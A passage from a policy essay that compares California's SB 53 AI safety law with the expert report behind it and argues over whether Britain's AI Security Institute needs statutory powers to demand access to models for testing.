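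Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he expanded it and said that the new parts followed the experts' recommendations. The final law matches the report closely, except on independent evaluation:

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 requires |
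|---|---|
| Companies should disclose more about their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| The state should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Companies may not punish employees who work on such risks for reporting a catastrophic danger |
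| Independent experts should evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but don't have to use any |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill. Independent auditing was the recommendation that would have given outsiders the most power over companies, and it had the least success in the legislature.

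The votes suggest that the report did little to persuade the legislature. In its final votes, the state Senate passed the 2024 bill by roughly three to one and SB 53 by 29 to 8. Most legislators had been willing to pass a stricter law before the experts wrote the report. Newsom did change his position, signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the 2024 bill.

The report seems more likely to have served as a guide to what Newsom would accept than to have convinced him. He had already said when he vetoed the first bill that he wanted some kind of regulation. SB 53 was also easier to sign, because it mostly requires companies to disclose information and Anthropic had endorsed it. Wiener knew that Newsom would find it awkward to reject a bill modelled on the advice of experts he had chosen himself.

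This is influence, since the law might otherwise have looked quite different or not have passed. But it is weak evidence of how politicians respond to unwelcome reports they didn't request, because Newsom had promised to act and the legislature was keen to help. A request for advice suggests that a politician is ready to act, but a bill awaiting signature is stronger evidence. British ministers, for example, ordered Exercise Cygnus, the rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, and then did not finish acting on most of its lessons.

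### An assessor without legal powers

SB 53 requires companies to publish information but doesn't give California the right to test their models. Britain has a government institute that tests models but can't require companies to hand them over. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before a model's release, disclosure of incidents, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about safety. An assessor that relies on companies' goodwill also has a reason to avoid criticizing them. In the Lords debate that Parallel Parliament records, Lord Clement-Jones said that voluntary approaches were failing and asked for binding legislation "with clear mandates, not advisory powers".

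Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Her successor as AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said much the same in April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, and described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. Oversight at the point of use makes sense for software that helps a hospital read scans, because a medical regulator can check it, but much less sense for the danger in the letter to Burnham. A company that uses AI to build better AI on its own premises may not have released anything, so there may be no point of use for a regulator to watch.

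One better reply is that the institute gets access and still publishes results unflattering to companies, such as those on weak safeguards and on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. If goodwill had made the institute timid, we would expect fewer findings like these. But they are only moderately reassuring, because outsiders can't see any tests a company refused or any wording staff softened to keep a company friendly.

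Legal powers might also achieve less than their supporters hope. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, where Parliament has no direct authority. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by delaying its release there. A company that has to cooperate could also do the minimum, providing the model but not the engineers' time and technical information that make tests useful. The institute doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, though by then it is too late to stop their release.

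These are good reasons to keep companies cooperative, but not to do without a legal power. A company is most likely to refuse a test when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result, which is when the public most needs one. The institute would rarely have to use the power if companies knew it existed. The idea isn't especially radical, since the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand access to the most widely used kinds of model to evaluate them.

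Access alone would not make anyone act on the AI Security Institute's findings. The American finding on greenhouse gases led to regulation because the Clean Air Act required it. No comparable law applies to the institute's findings, so ministers could read a frightening report and do nothing. The committee's proposed power to restrict or halt the use of a model would come closer to such a law, especially if ministers had to give reasons for not using the power.

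At present a company loses little by letting the institute test its model, because a bad result has no automatic consequences. If Parliament let officials block a model because of a bad result before it made testing mandatory, companies would have a strong reason to stop volunteering. The institute would then know less about the most dangerous models than it does now.
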